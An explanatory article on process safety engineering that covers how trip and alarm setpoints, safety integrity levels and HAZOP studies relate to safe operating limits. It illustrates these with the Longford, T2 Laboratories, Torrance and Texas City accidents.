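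The alarm point reaches the top of the normal range when the temperature rises at about 2.5 °C a minute. That figure helps set a value for another row of the worksheet that also lacked one, "more feed flow". CCPS describes controlling a reaction by adding one reactant slowly, so that the heat depends on the feed rate. If the normal feed raises the temperature by 2 °C a minute without cooling, a feed about 23% faster raises it by 2.5 °C a minute. Keeping the alarm 5 °C clear of the normal range limits the feed to about 7% above its normal rate.

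For a lower limit, the engineer adds the allowances to the safe limit instead of subtracting them. One of Akintoye and Harrow's examples is the liquid at the bottom of a distillation column in a para-xylene plant. The liquid normally fills 33% of the space, the trip point is 20%, and vapour could break through into the pipe that should carry only liquid if the level falls below 5%.

Akintoye and Harrow use the same arithmetic in reverse. They start from a proposed setting and divide its distance from the design limit by the rate of change to get the time available. In the same plant, the column's pressure is normally 0.6 bar above atmospheric, with a setting of 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. A compressor's discharge temperature is normally 62 °C, with a setting of 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C. When the engineers simulated a closed valve above the column and a loss of refrigerant upstream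 of the compressor, the pressure and temperature reached their limits in much less than 20 minutes. The liquid level did too when they cut off the feed. They concluded that an alarm could not count as a safeguard in any of the three cases.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a constant rate of rise, but a runaway accelerates. With the activation energy used earlier, a reaction would go about seven times as fast at 147 °C as at 120 °C with the same amount of material left to react. The engineer should therefore use the fastest rate expected between the alarm and the safe limit, or simulate the whole event. Akintoye and Harrow do the simple calculation first, then check it against a simulation of the plant.

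Allowing five minutes for the trip to take effect also assumes that little unreacted material has built up in the vessel, because stopping the feed does not remove what is already there. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the mixture is at 150 °C when the trip acts, which leaves a margin of 10 °C. With an adiabatic rise of 100 °C and no cooling, the reaction of a tenth of the reactant uses up that margin. If a fifth is unreacted, the mixture will reach 170 °C even though the trip worked. The trip point of 147 °C is therefore safe only if something else, such as the conditions on the stirrer and the minimum temperature for feeding, keeps the unreacted amount below a tenth.

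Equipment also slows down with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) discusses a common rule that a trip should take no more than half the time available. In the reactor, the temperature takes 6.5 minutes to rise from the trip point to the safe limit, and the trip takes 5 minutes. To meet the rule, the engineer would have to lower the trip point to 137 °C. Even at the slower rate of heating, the alarm would then drop to 117 °C, which is inside the normal range.

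Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary, because it doesn't depend on the type of equipment or how long it will be in service. Over ten years, the rule is equivalent to the trip getting 7% slower every year. Dearden suggests 2% a year for valves and sensors that handle clean fluids and 0.5% for electrical parts that the process doesn't affect. If the reactor's whole 5 minutes grew by 2% a year, it would be 6.1 minutes after ten years, and a trip point of about 145 °C would allow for that. This seems better than the blanket rule, although Dearden offers the percentages "for want of anything better" and wants plants to replace them with their own test results.

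Engineers also disagree about when the available time, usually called "process safety time", begins. Dearden counts it from the trip point. In Akintoye and Harrow's equation it starts at the alarm, and in IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, it starts at the original failure. If the reactor's cooling fails at 120 °C, these definitions give 6.5, 16.5 and 20 minutes respectively. Gould (2025), an engineer at the contractor Fluor, avoids the confusion by splitting the total into the time before the trip point and the time after it. Anyone who copies a process safety time from one document to another should check which definition it uses.

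In some plants the trip measures one thing and the safe limit applies to another. Gould's article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) includes a system that loses its cooling water spray. The proposed trip acts at 400 °C, but the limit is 280 °C in the wall of a pipe at the edge of the unit. The trip can be set above the limit because the pipe wall heats up more slowly. Subtracting one temperature from the other can't show whether the trip will act in time, but a simulation showed that the trip, which needs an estimated 15 to 60 seconds, should act before the wall reaches 280 °C.

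Setting a limit involves so many choices that two competent engineers can set different limits for the same vessel. *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S-O-L (Out of Luck)*, a conference paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that companies use a surprising number of different methods. *From theory to practice* (Senthilvelan, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some plants set limits so close to normal operation that the equipment is hard to run, and others leave too little margin between the limits and the design rating.

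### Fuel tanks after Buncefield

The HSE report applies the same method to three large storage tanks. The variable is the liquid level and the deviation is "more level". The safe limit is the overfill level, at which the tank spills or is damaged. A tank has no chemical reactions to account for and fills at a known rate, so these are some of the clearest published examples of how to set a limit.

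The first tank has a fixed roof, is 20 metres high and holds 10,000 cubic metres. It fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by up to 4 centimetres a minute. HSE allows two minutes for the trip to stop the flow completely, including time to close a second valve if the first fails. The level can rise 8 centimetres in that time, so the trip point is 19.92 metres. HSE allows another five minutes, or 20 centimetres, for the response to the alarm.

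| | Fixed roof | Internal floating roof | External floating roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of tank wall | 20 m | 20 m | 22 m |
| Overfill level | 20.00 m | 19.50 m | 20.40 m |
| Upper setting | 19.92 m (trip) | 19.42 m (trip) | 20.00 m (alarm only) |
| Alarm point | 19.72 m | 19.22 m | 19.60 m |
| Normal fill level | Not given | 19.02 m | 19.20 m |

The second tank has the same dimensions and fill rate as the first, but a roof inside it floats on the liquid. That roof is 25 centimetres deep and would hit a stiffening bar 25 centimetres below the top of the wall. The overfill level is therefore half a metre lower than in the first tank, and every other setting moves down with it. The weakest-part rule applies here too, because the roof would be damaged before the tank overflowed.

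The third tank has no automatic trip, so people have to respond at both settings. Its owner timed emergency drills on all its tanks and adopted a cautious 10 minutes for every one, to keep the settings standard and clear. This tank's level rises about 40 centimetres in 10 minutes. The owner uses that gap between each level and the next, going down from the overfill level to the upper alarm, the lower alarm, the normal fill level and an extra warning at 18.80 metres that tells operators to get ready to stop filling. The 10 minutes is the only response time in these examples that HSE supports with measurements.

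None of the three calculations includes a separate term for measurement error, yet a gauge that read 8 centimetres low would use up the whole margin for the trip. HSE calls the 8 centimetres a bare minimum and says the plant may need to add to it for level surges and for liquid that expands as it warms.

The alarm times are also much shorter than the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow require. To give the operator of the first tank 20 minutes, the alarm would have to be 80 centimetres below the trip instead of 20, which would reduce storage by about 300 cubic metres, or 3% of the tank. HSE expects the alarm only to make it less likely that the level reaches the trip. Five minutes may be enough for that, but a plant that wanted to count the alarm as a safeguard in its own right would have to prove that its operators could respond in time.

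### Whether to fit a trip, and how reliable it must be

The calculations above show where a trip should act. They don't show whether the plant needs one, or how often it may fail to work. Many companies answer those questions with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The team takes one scenario, usually from the HAZOP worksheet, and estimates how often its cause occurs. It then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails:

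```
frequency of the accident = frequency of the cause
                            × probability that the other necessary conditions are present
                            × probability that safeguard 1 fails
                            × probability that safeguard 2 fails × ...
```

In an example from CCPS, the level control on a tank of acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid, fails once in ten years. The overflow could kill up to three people, and the company will tolerate that no more than once in 100,000 years. The safeguards therefore have to reduce the frequency by a factor of 10,000. An automatic shut-off on the feed pump fails one time in 100. A gas detector that closes an emergency valve fails one time in ten, and so does an alarm that shuts down the ventilation of a nearby building. Multiplied together, these failure rates give one in 10,000, which just meets the target.

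The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent of the cause and of each other. The imaginary reactor's temperature controller gets no credit against loss of cooling water, because it works by opening the cooling-water valve. A tank alarm also gets no credit if it uses the gauge whose failure caused the overflow. If an operator's mistake caused the deviation, HSE's simplest approach is to assume that the same person will not respond correctly to the alarm either. CCPS admits that complete independence is unachievable, since a plant's safeguards often share a power supply and a maintenance crew.

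Once the team knows how much more risk reduction it needs, IEC 61511 sets the requirements for the trip that must provide it. The standard grades trips by safety integrity level (SIL). Singapore's Ministry of Manpower explains in its *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations* (2020) that a SIL 1 trip reduces the risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and a SIL 2 trip by a factor of up to 1,000. A trip that needs to provide only a factor of 10 or less does not need a SIL. If it must provide more than 10, the company must follow the standard from the first design through testing and maintenance until it removes the equipment. HSE's benchmark for large petrol tanks is an automatic SIL 1 system.

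An alarm that depends on an operator gets much less credit. HSE assumes that such an alarm fails at least one time in ten, however good the instrument is, unless the company has designed and assessed the whole arrangement, including the operator, under the standard. Even then, the arrangement cannot qualify as SIL 2.

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once in ten years and the company will tolerate a burst vessel once in 100,000 years. The safeguards must reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. If the bursting disc fails one time in 100, a factor of 100 remains. If the reactor heats at 2 °C a minute, the company might show that its operators can respond within 10 minutes, and credit the alarm with a factor of 10. The trip would then need to supply only the remaining factor of 10, which doesn't require a SIL. At 3 °C a minute the alarm is useless, and the trip has to supply the full 100,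 at the top of the SIL 1 range. A company that required 20 minutes for operators to respond would need the SIL 1 trip at either rate.

The speed of the process affects how reliable the trip must be, because it determines whether the alarm counts as protection. But reliability cannot make up for a bad setting. If someone moved the trip from 147 to 155 °C to avoid nuisance shutdowns, its SIL would stay the same, and the mixture could reach 168 °C with every component working as designed. A trip set correctly at 147 °C would also fail if its valve had rusted open.

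The yes/no conditions in the worksheet have no setpoint, but they need the same scrutiny. HSE estimates how often a human error will start an accident by multiplying how often people do the task by the chance of a mistake each time. If the reactor's operator adds catalyst to one batch a week, with a 1% chance of forgetting it each time, the company can expect about one forgotten catalyst every two years.

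The proposed safeguard was for a second person to confirm the catalyst. HSE is sceptical of such checks because the second person may trust an experienced colleague or be reluctant to question one. Also, if finishing the step is the signal for the check, nobody calls the checker when the step is forgotten. The worksheet's condition, "feed only after confirmation", avoids that problem because the batch can't go ahead without the check. But the checker could still sign without looking, and HSE advises claiming no risk reduction for the check if in doubt.

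## Does the study set the limits or need them first?

The imaginary reactor's limits began as rows in a HAZOP worksheet, and the engineer calculated their values afterwards. US law appears to require the opposite order. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the online text of the federal rule 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to compile written information about a process before they carry out any hazard analysis of it, and HAZOP is one of the six methods it names for that analysis. As the rule stood in August 2026, the written information had to include safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, so a team following the rule would have those limits before it began a HAZOP.

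### What the US rule does and doesn't put first

The rule puts safe limits in the information that the employer compiles first, and operating limits in the written operating procedures, along with the consequences of a deviation and the steps to correct or avoid it. It doesn't specify whether the operating limits come before or after the hazard analysis. For a new plant, it only requires both the procedures and the analysis to be ready before any dangerous chemicals enter the process. An employer can therefore use a HAZOP study to choose its operating limits and still comply.

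There is also an exception for safe limits. If the original technical information no longer exists, as at some old plants, the employer may develop it alongside the hazard analysis, in enough detail to support that analysis.

After safe limits, the next item on the rule's list is an evaluation of the consequences of deviations, including the effects on employees' safety and health. The employer must do this before the study too, but it is also the HAZOP team's job, so it is harder to fit into a strict sequence than the limits are. A sensible reading is that the employer prepares a first version from the design documents and the team then tests it.

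### What counts as "high" temperature

Whatever the law requires, it helps to have figures at the start. Suppose the reactor team reaches "more temperature" without any. One member pictures 125 °C and a spoiled batch, while another pictures 200 °C and a burst vessel. They could disagree about the safeguards for some time before noticing that they are discussing different events. If they have a normal range of 100 to 120 °C and a provisional safe limit, they can ask whether a loss of cooling could heat the mixture from that range to the limit.

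The team needs the normal range more urgently than the safe limit. The range is part of the design intent, so without it nobody can say when the temperature has deviated. The safe limit helps the team judge how serious the deviation is. If the limit is missing, the team can assume the worst credible case and ask an engineer to calculate it later, as in the reactor worksheet. That works for a few rows, but if half the rows depend on calculations nobody has done, the team is mostly guessing at the consequences.

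So the study does need some limits first, but those limits may be wrong, and the list may be incomplete.

### Comparing the limits table with the worksheet

In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, the consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson write that hazard analyses "typically do not provide the actual limits". They refer auditors to the compiled process information for the values, but also advise them to compare a plant's limits table with its hazard analysis, which can reveal missing variables.

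The auditor first searches the worksheets for deviations that lead to a dangerous event. If a HAZOP team found that high flow could cause a release, the table should contain a limit for high flow. The auditor then reviews the safeguards in the same way, because a high-flow alarm or a pressure relief valve suggests that somebody once thought flow or pressure needed a limit. Finally, the auditor checks the table against the equipment's design files.

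The comparison can also expose a doubtful value. In one of the consultants' examples, the limits table gives a safe limit of 100 pounds per square inch, but the relief valve is set to open at 150. Either the vessel could exceed its safe limit by half before the valve opens, or it can safely hold 150 and the table is too cautious. The auditor can't tell which from the two documents, so has to ask.

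According to Chemical Processing, variables are often missing from the limits table because operations and engineering staff write it without consulting the hazard analysis. A large process may need hundreds of limits, so gaps are easy to overlook. The rule has required an audit every three years since 1992, and the oldest plants have had seven to nine of them, yet Klein and Thompson still find these problems. They report their experience as consultants and don't say what proportion of plants have incomplete tables.

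The worksheet can also improve the explanation beside each limit. Klein and Thompson find tables that list the consequence of high pressure as "lifting the PSV" (opening the pressure safety valve). An operator needs to know what happens if the valve fails, such as a burst vessel and a toxic release. A properly completed HAZOP worksheet records this.

An auditor could also check the other way, by looking for limits with no matching deviation. Such a limit may concern only product quality, or the HAZOP team may have missed a hazard. Neither check will find a variable that is absent from both documents.

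### Limits that depend on the chosen safeguards

WorkSafe New Zealand treats limits as both an input to a safety assessment and a result of it. Its guideline lists the facility's design limits among the data to gather beforehand, and "critical operating parameters", its term for safe limits, among the results. The assessment is broader than a HAZOP study and may use other techniques, but the same order would work for a HAZOP.

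The guideline says that the assessment should identify these parameters "for the selected controls". The company can't set some limits, such as the minimum number of staff, until it has chosen its safeguards. No manufacturer supplies a rating for staffing, but the company can get the number almost directly from the worksheet. If the worksheet relies on one operator to watch the control panel and another to walk out and close a valve by hand, the plant needs at least two trained people on every shift.

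The minimum metal temperature depends on the steel. A HAZOP team can discover that a pipe might get too cold, for example when liquefied gas escapes through it and the evaporating gas chills the metal. But a materials engineer still has to determine the temperature at which the pipe becomes brittle.

### Which parts of a limit the study supplies

A limit has a variable, a direction, a reason and usually a value. The table shows how a good study might change the limits for the imaginary reactor. The figure of 195 °C is newly made up to illustrate a company that considered only the strength of the reactor vessel.

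| Variable | Limit before the study | What the team notices | Limit after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 195 °C, from the vessel's pressure rating | The condenser is weaker than the vessel, and nobody has tested the mixture for decomposition | 160 °C, after tests and calculation |
| Low temperature | None | Unreacted feed builds up when the vessel is cold | A minimum for feeding, which an engineer must calculate |
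| Feed rate | None | A faster feed could produce more heat than the jacket can remove | 7% above normal, after calculation |
| Stirring | None | Unreacted feed builds up when the stirrer stops | Feed only while the stirrer is turning |

For low temperature, feed rate and stirring, the team identified which variable needed a limit, in which direction, and why. For high temperature, which already had a limit, the team gave a better reason and made the company recalculate the value. The team could write almost all of the stirring condition itself, but the numbers for temperature and feed rate came from outside the meeting.

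The claim that a HAZOP study is the source of operating limits is therefore much more reasonable if it means that plant staff learn from the study what to limit and why. It is wrong if "limit" means the number. Even in the first sense, the study isn't the only source, because a designer may know that the vessel needs a maximum pressure before anyone mentions a guide word.

Senthilvelan and colleagues report that plants have trouble identifying their limits accurately and are unsure how to determine appropriate ones. A HAZOP study can help identify limits insofar as that means knowing which variables matter, but it gives little help in determining appropriate values.

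A survey by the consultancy exida suggests that some companies may also work backwards. For *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S-O-L (Out of Luck)*, exida asked 150 specialists in automatic safety systems which piece of information was most important for establishing safe operating limits. Just over half (51%) chose either the trip and relief-valve settings or the normal operating limits. Other answers included design constraints and the equipment's mechanical integrity limits.

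A relief-valve setting is a defensible starting point for a safe limit if an engineer chose it from the vessel's rating, but a trip point is a poor one because the engineer should have calculated it from the safe limit. If someone raises the reactor's trip from 147 to 155 °C and the company then derives its safe limit from the trip, the safe limit will rise too, and the records will no longer show the mistake. The survey combined the two kinds of setting in one answer, so it doesn't show how many respondents would start from a trip point. People who work on trips every day may also think of them first.

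### Repeating the study after changes

If the study needs provisional limits and then changes them, the two have to alternate:

```
design data --> provisional limits --> HAZOP study --> revised limits --> operation
                        ^                                                     |
                        |                                                     |
                        +------ change, incident or periodic review <---------+
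```

The US rule requires a team to update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years. Employers must also review most changes before making them, unless they are replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. If a change affects the safe limits or the operating procedures, they must update those too. WorkSafe New Zealand leaves the interval to the company's safety management system but lists events that should prompt a review. These include the discovery of a new hazard, a safeguard that no longer reduces the risk enough, and a request from a workers' health and safety representative with reasonable grounds.

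A modest increase in throughput can make a limit unsafe even if nobody changes the setting. The first fuel tank in the HSE report filled at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and its trip acted 8 centimetres below the overfill level. If a new pump raised the rate to 1,500 cubic metres an hour, the level would rise 5 centimetres a minute instead of 4. The trip takes two minutes to stop the flow, so the level would rise another 10 centimetres and end 2 centimetres above the overfill level.

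A new pump should at least prompt a formal review, but gradual changes, such as longer gaps between maintenance visits, may not. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) describes a review called a Delta HAZOP, which is aimed at these "creeping" changes. According to the guidance, a repeated HAZOP study tends to find fewer significant problems after two or three cycles, so a Delta HAZOP team concentrates on what has changed. The team examines operating data, maintenance records, near misses and how many times each safety device has acted. Its questions include whether the plant still operates within its design envelope and whether the original assumptions still hold.

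The name is slightly misleading because the team doesn't use guide words and, according to the guidance, the technique is not a HAZOP as IEC defines it. It depends on a sound earlier study of the working plant, so it is unsuitable where that study was poor or where a serious incident has happened since. Companies must also check that local law accepts it. The argument that it finds more than a repeated HAZOP draws on work by Paul Kenny of ExxonMobil, who sponsored the guidance, so an independent comparison would be useful.

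The guidance includes a worked example about a plant that adds chlorine to drinking water. Ten years after the last HAZOP study, automatic shutdowns for low chlorine had increased from one a year to about five. Operators restarted the plant quickly each time and found no fault, so nobody completed an investigation. The Delta HAZOP team compared the shutdowns with the maintenance records and saw that, seven years earlier, the company had extended the maintenance interval for the water pumps' electrical controls from one year to four, with no formal review on record. The team concluded that an intermittent electrical supply was probably making the water flow drop.

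The shutdown system worked every time, and the public's water stayed safe. But when failures become five times as frequent, the safeguards need to be more reliable. If the imaginary reactor lost its cooling once every two years instead of once every ten, its safeguards would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 50,000. With the same credit as before for the bursting disc and the alarm, the trip would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 50 instead of 10. It would then need to meet SIL 1, even though its setpoint would still be 147 °C.

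One of the changes in the chlorine example came from the earlier HAZOP. That team worried that the strainers in front of the pumps might clog, and asked the company to review how often it maintained them. The company instead enlarged the mesh from 5 to 15 millimetres. This solved the clogging but let larger particles through to the pumps. The records showed no damage, though the Delta HAZOP team noted that the pumps' protection might need further review. The plant may now need a limit on particle size that it didn't need before.

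## What happened where a deviation or its limit was missing?

At the chlorine plant, the shutdown system worked every time and nobody was harmed. Four well-known accidents ended much worse. In three of them, the company had overlooked a deviation or had no sound limit for it. In the fourth, staff didn't follow the company's procedure.

Most of the information below about the three American accidents comes from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies. A Royal Commission chaired by Daryl Dawson, a former High Court judge, investigated the Australian accident.

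### Longford, 1998: less temperature

Esso's plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, processed natural gas. Gas Plant 1, one of three gas plants there, used an oil to absorb the heavier hydrocarbons from the gas. Engineers call this oil "lean" before it absorbs them and "rich" afterwards.

At 8:19 am on 25 September 1998, a pump stopped and the operators couldn't restart it. According to Clarke (2000), they kept the plant running and the flow of lean oil failed. *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*, by Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, describes how condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, then got into the rich oil. More of the mixture than usual flashed into vapour on its way to the next tank, chilling the remaining liquid. The cold spread to a reboiler, a heat exchanger that normally boils the liquid at the bottom of a column, and made its steel brittle.

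The vessel fractured at about 12:26 pm. The escaping vapour caught fire, killing two employees and injuring eight. Homes and factories in Victoria lost their gas for 9 to 19 days. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that this affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about $1.3 billion.

A HAZOP would describe the accident as "no flow" of lean oil in one node leading to "less temperature" in another. The limit for "less temperature" is a minimum metal temperature.

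Esso had not done a HAZOP study of Gas Plant 1. Clarke reports that the company had studied the other two gas plants but postponed this one several times. It had carried out two periodic risk assessments and had a system for reporting near misses. However, staff generally didn't report process upsets as incidents, and they didn't report a cold-temperature upset a month before the accident.

Esso's own safety management system required the missing study, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. The Commission found that with a study, Esso's staff would not have remained "ignorant of the hazards associated with a loss of lean oil ...". The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, quotes the report's more general finding that the lack of adequate procedures for identifying hazards in the plant "contributed to the occurrence of the explosion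 and fire". The Commission concluded that the main cause was Esso's failure to give its employees the knowledge they needed to deal with the events of that morning.

Esso's parent company, Exxon, was more cautious. Its internal report found that a detailed HAZOP "might" have identified the low-temperature hazard, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999). Exxon had an obvious interest in saying "might", but it is hard to be sure what a HAZOP team would have noticed, because the study was never done.

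Neither finding establishes that a HAZOP would have supplied the steel's minimum temperature, but the operators may not have needed that figure. More than four hours passed between the pump stopping and the vessel breaking, far longer than any of the response times in the HSE examples. A yes/no rule to shut the plant down if the lean oil flow stopped and couldn't be restarted would probably have been enough, and a HAZOP team could have written it without laboratory tests.

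### T2 Laboratories, 2007: more temperature

T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive called MCMT. In the first step of each batch, an operator heated sodium metal with a solvent called diglyme and another liquid, which reacted with the sodium and gave off hydrogen and a lot of heat. CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) gives the relevant temperatures.

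| Temperature | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 99 °C | The sodium has melted, and the operator starts the stirrer |
| 149 °C | The operator turns off the heating, and the reaction keeps warming the mixture |
| 182 °C | The operator starts the cooling |
| 193 °C | The highest temperature that T2's chemist reached in laboratory tests |
| 199 °C | Above this, sodium reacts with the solvent in CSB's tests |

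On 19 December 2007, the mixture reached the point where cooling should have started but kept getting hotter. At 1:23 pm, the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later, the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

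The CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The cooling jacket took city water through a single supply valve, and the operator had no backup ready to use. An earlier version of the operating procedures explained what to do if the cooling failed, but the version in use that day didn't.

The reaction with the solvent was far more violent than the intended one. In CSB's sealed test cells, it raised the temperature by about 1,300 °C a minute and the pressure by about 2,200 bar a minute. T2's owners probably didn't know about this reaction. The chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor and reported no extreme heating, but he had stopped 6 °C below the temperature at which CSB found the solvent reaction. The small reactor also needed no cooling, but the production reactor, which held about 9,300 litres, did.

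Because the company did not know what the chemicals could do, it had no way to choose a suitable setting for the reactor's pressure relief. The rupture disk was set at 400 pounds per square inch (28 bar) and the vessel was rated for 600 (41 bar), so anyone who considered only the equipment would have thought the setting safe. But at the rate measured in the test cells, the pressure would climb from 400 to 600 in less than half a second. CSB thinks it unlikely that a disk of any size set at 400 could have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A setting of 75 (5 bar) would probably have worked, because the liquids would have boiled off during the first reaction and carried the heat away.

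One of T2's design consultants had told the company it needed a HAZOP, but CSB found no evidence that anyone did one. In CSB's view, a comprehensive study "likely would have identified the need for testing" of the reaction's heat and speed, and shown the limits of the cooling and relief systems. This is a modest claim, since a team could notice that nobody had tested above 193 °C without knowing about a second reaction.

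T2 might not have acted on a HAZOP recommendation. Its first production batch heated up unexpectedly, the fifth ran away, and the tenth also got hotter than the company expected. T2 changed the recipe each time and carried on, without sending a sample for testing even after the runaway. At batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, apparently without any new analysis.

The US rule that requires companies to record safe limits didn't apply to T2. The company used none of the chemicals on the rule's list, and tests showed that the mixture didn't meet the definition of a flammable liquid.

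CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) covers an accident in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024. The report lists safe operating limits and the understanding of chemical reaction hazards among its safety issues.

### Torrance, 2015: reverse flow

The ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, had a unit that broke heavy oil into petrol with a hot powdered catalyst. The catalyst circulated between a reactor full of oil vapour and a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burned soot-like deposits off the catalyst. Slide valves between the vessels kept the oil vapour and air apart, because they can explode if they mix. Exhaust from the regenerator went to an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates that give off sparks.

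The unit also had a standby state called Safe Park, in which the oil feed stopped but hydrocarbons remained in the main distillation column. Two barriers were supposed to keep those hydrocarbons away from the air. One was a plug of catalyst on top of the closed slide valve, and the other was steam, which operators fed into the reactor to keep its pressure above the column's. If the reactor's pressure fell too low, vapour would flow back into it from the column.

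CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how both barriers failed. On 16 February 2015, vibration in the expander, a machine in the exhaust line, caused the unit to switch to Safe Park. Six years of abrasive catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the slide valve, so the catalyst drained through within minutes instead of forming a plug, and steam was the only barrier left.

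Managers wanted to open the expander for inspection without shutting the unit down. They had done this once before, in 2012, using a written exception to the refinery's safety rules called a Variance, and decided to use it again. The Variance set a minimum steam flow to the reactor of 2,000 pounds an hour.

On the morning of 18 February, workers found steam blowing out of a joint that they needed to close off. To protect them, a supervisor ordered less steam. By 7:16, the flow through the reactor's main inlet pipe had fallen from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500. The pressure in the column was now higher than in the reactor, and hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve towards the precipitator. At 8:07, a gas monitor worn by a maintenance supervisor sounded. When more monitors went off at about 8:40, operators began to evacuate the unit. They raised the steam to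 35,000 pounds an hour, but the vapour had already passed the point where steam could hold it back, and the precipitator exploded at 8:48.

Four contractors were injured while running away and needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

The operators never went below the written limit. The main inlet alone was still getting almost four times the minimum, and the reactor as a whole, which also took steam from other pipes, was getting about nine times the minimum. ExxonMobil had done no analysis to justify the figure of 2,000 in 2012, and nobody checked it in 2015. One operator told CSB that he had asked his supervisor, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?" The supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

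The success in 2012 was also weak evidence for the number. That time a plug of catalyst did form on the valve, and the column was at about half the pressure. CSB can't tell from the plant's data whether the steam barrier was working in 2012.

Even a better limit on steam flow would have been a limit on the wrong variable. The steam was there to keep the reactor's pressure above the column's, and the flow needed to do that depends on the column's pressure. In 2015, a leaking heat exchanger was letting light hydrocarbons into the column and raising its pressure, so a steam flow that was enough one day might not be enough the next. Staff couldn't have told from the refinery's existing sensors when the reactor's pressure dropped below the column's. The CSB recommends measuring the pressure difference directly and shutting the unit down if it falls too low.

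The CSB admits that the leaking exchanger would be hard to find in a typical hazard analysis. That strengthens the case for a limit on the pressure difference, which would work even if nobody had thought of the leak. The imaginary reactor's temperature limit has the same advantage over an alarm on the cooling water. The Torrance accident also shows that the guideword "reverse" can lead to a numerical limit, although the usual response is a non-return valve.

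ExxonMobil had carried out hazard analyses in 2006, 2009 and 2014. CSB calls them process hazard analyses, a term that covers HAZOP and several other methods, so this case is not a direct test of HAZOP guide words. The 2006 team recognised that flammable vapour might reach the precipitator and recommended sensors that would switch it off. The company fitted carbon monoxide detectors instead, because its staff believed that any stray hydrocarbons would partly burn before reaching the precipitator and produce that gas. This was reasonable while the unit was hot. In Safe Park the unit was too cool for the hydrocarbons to burn, so they reached the precipitator without producing carbon monoxide for the detectors to pick up. None of the three analyses considered this possibility.

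CSB found that ExxonMobil had no safe operating limits for Safe Park. The company had procedures for entering and leaving that state but none for operating in it, although the US rule requires operating limits for temporary operations too. CSB says a sound procedure that specified limits and the conditions requiring a shutdown could have prevented the accident. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery's next owner wrote such a procedure and changed the controls so that the precipitator loses power whenever the main air blower stops.

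### Texas City, 2005: more level

At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, by contrast, procedures already covered the deviation. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit put too much liquid into its raffinate splitter, a tall distillation tower. CSB's *Accident*, the board's page on the case, reports that the tower flooded with hydrocarbons and that the resulting explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Many of the victims were in or near work trailers beside a vent stack.

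According to BP's interim *Texas City Investigation Report*, the pressure in the tower rose quickly until it exceeded the setting of the relief valves. The valves opened and discharged liquid into a drum connected to the stack. The drum overfilled, and liquid left the stack in what a later digest of the case (CSB, 2025) calls a "geyser-like release". Vapour from the release then ignited.

The relief valves may have protected the tower, but they moved the hazard elsewhere. In 2002, BP had considered connecting the splitter to a flare, which burns off unwanted vapour, but decided against it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. CSB's lead investigator said a properly sized drum and flare would have contained the liquid and burned the vapour safely.

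BP and CSB explained the overfilling differently. BP's final report, summarised in EHS Today's *BP* (2005), blamed staff for failing to follow established policies and procedures. On that account, the rule itself was adequate. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, CSB placed responsibility throughout the company.

The refinery's own history supports CSB's view. Investigators looked at 16 earlier start-ups of the splitter, going back to 2000, and found abnormally high pressure in the tower in eight of them. Overfilling may not have caused all eight, because other faults can raise the pressure. But one careless shift can't explain why the tower left its normal range in half of its start-ups over five years. When a process regularly leaves its normal range and nothing terrible happens, operators have some reason to think the limits are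 cautious.

WorkSafe New Zealand's advice to investigate every crossed limit would have applied to all eight. An investigator might have found, before the seventeenth start-up, that the procedure was hard to follow and needed rewriting, or that it was sound and the supervisors weren't enforcing it.

Esso had also tried to blame its workers for Longford, particularly the man at the control panel of Gas Plant 1. Dawson rejected this. Workers can disobey a limit only if they have been told about it, and Esso hadn't taught its operators that losing the lean oil was dangerous.

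### Four failures and their remedies

These accidents need different remedies. The table separates what a good HAZOP study could have contributed from what the company would have had to find elsewhere.

| Failure | Clearest example | What a HAZOP could have added | What had to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | Longford | The link between lost oil flow and a cold vessel | The temperature at which the steel turns brittle |
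| Missing chemical knowledge | T2 | The question of what happens above 193 °C | Laboratory tests |
| An operating mode left out | Torrance | Backflow during standby | The pressure difference needed, and a gauge to measure it |
| A limit not obeyed | Texas City | A clear account of what overfilling could do | Supervision, and investigation of earlier start-ups |

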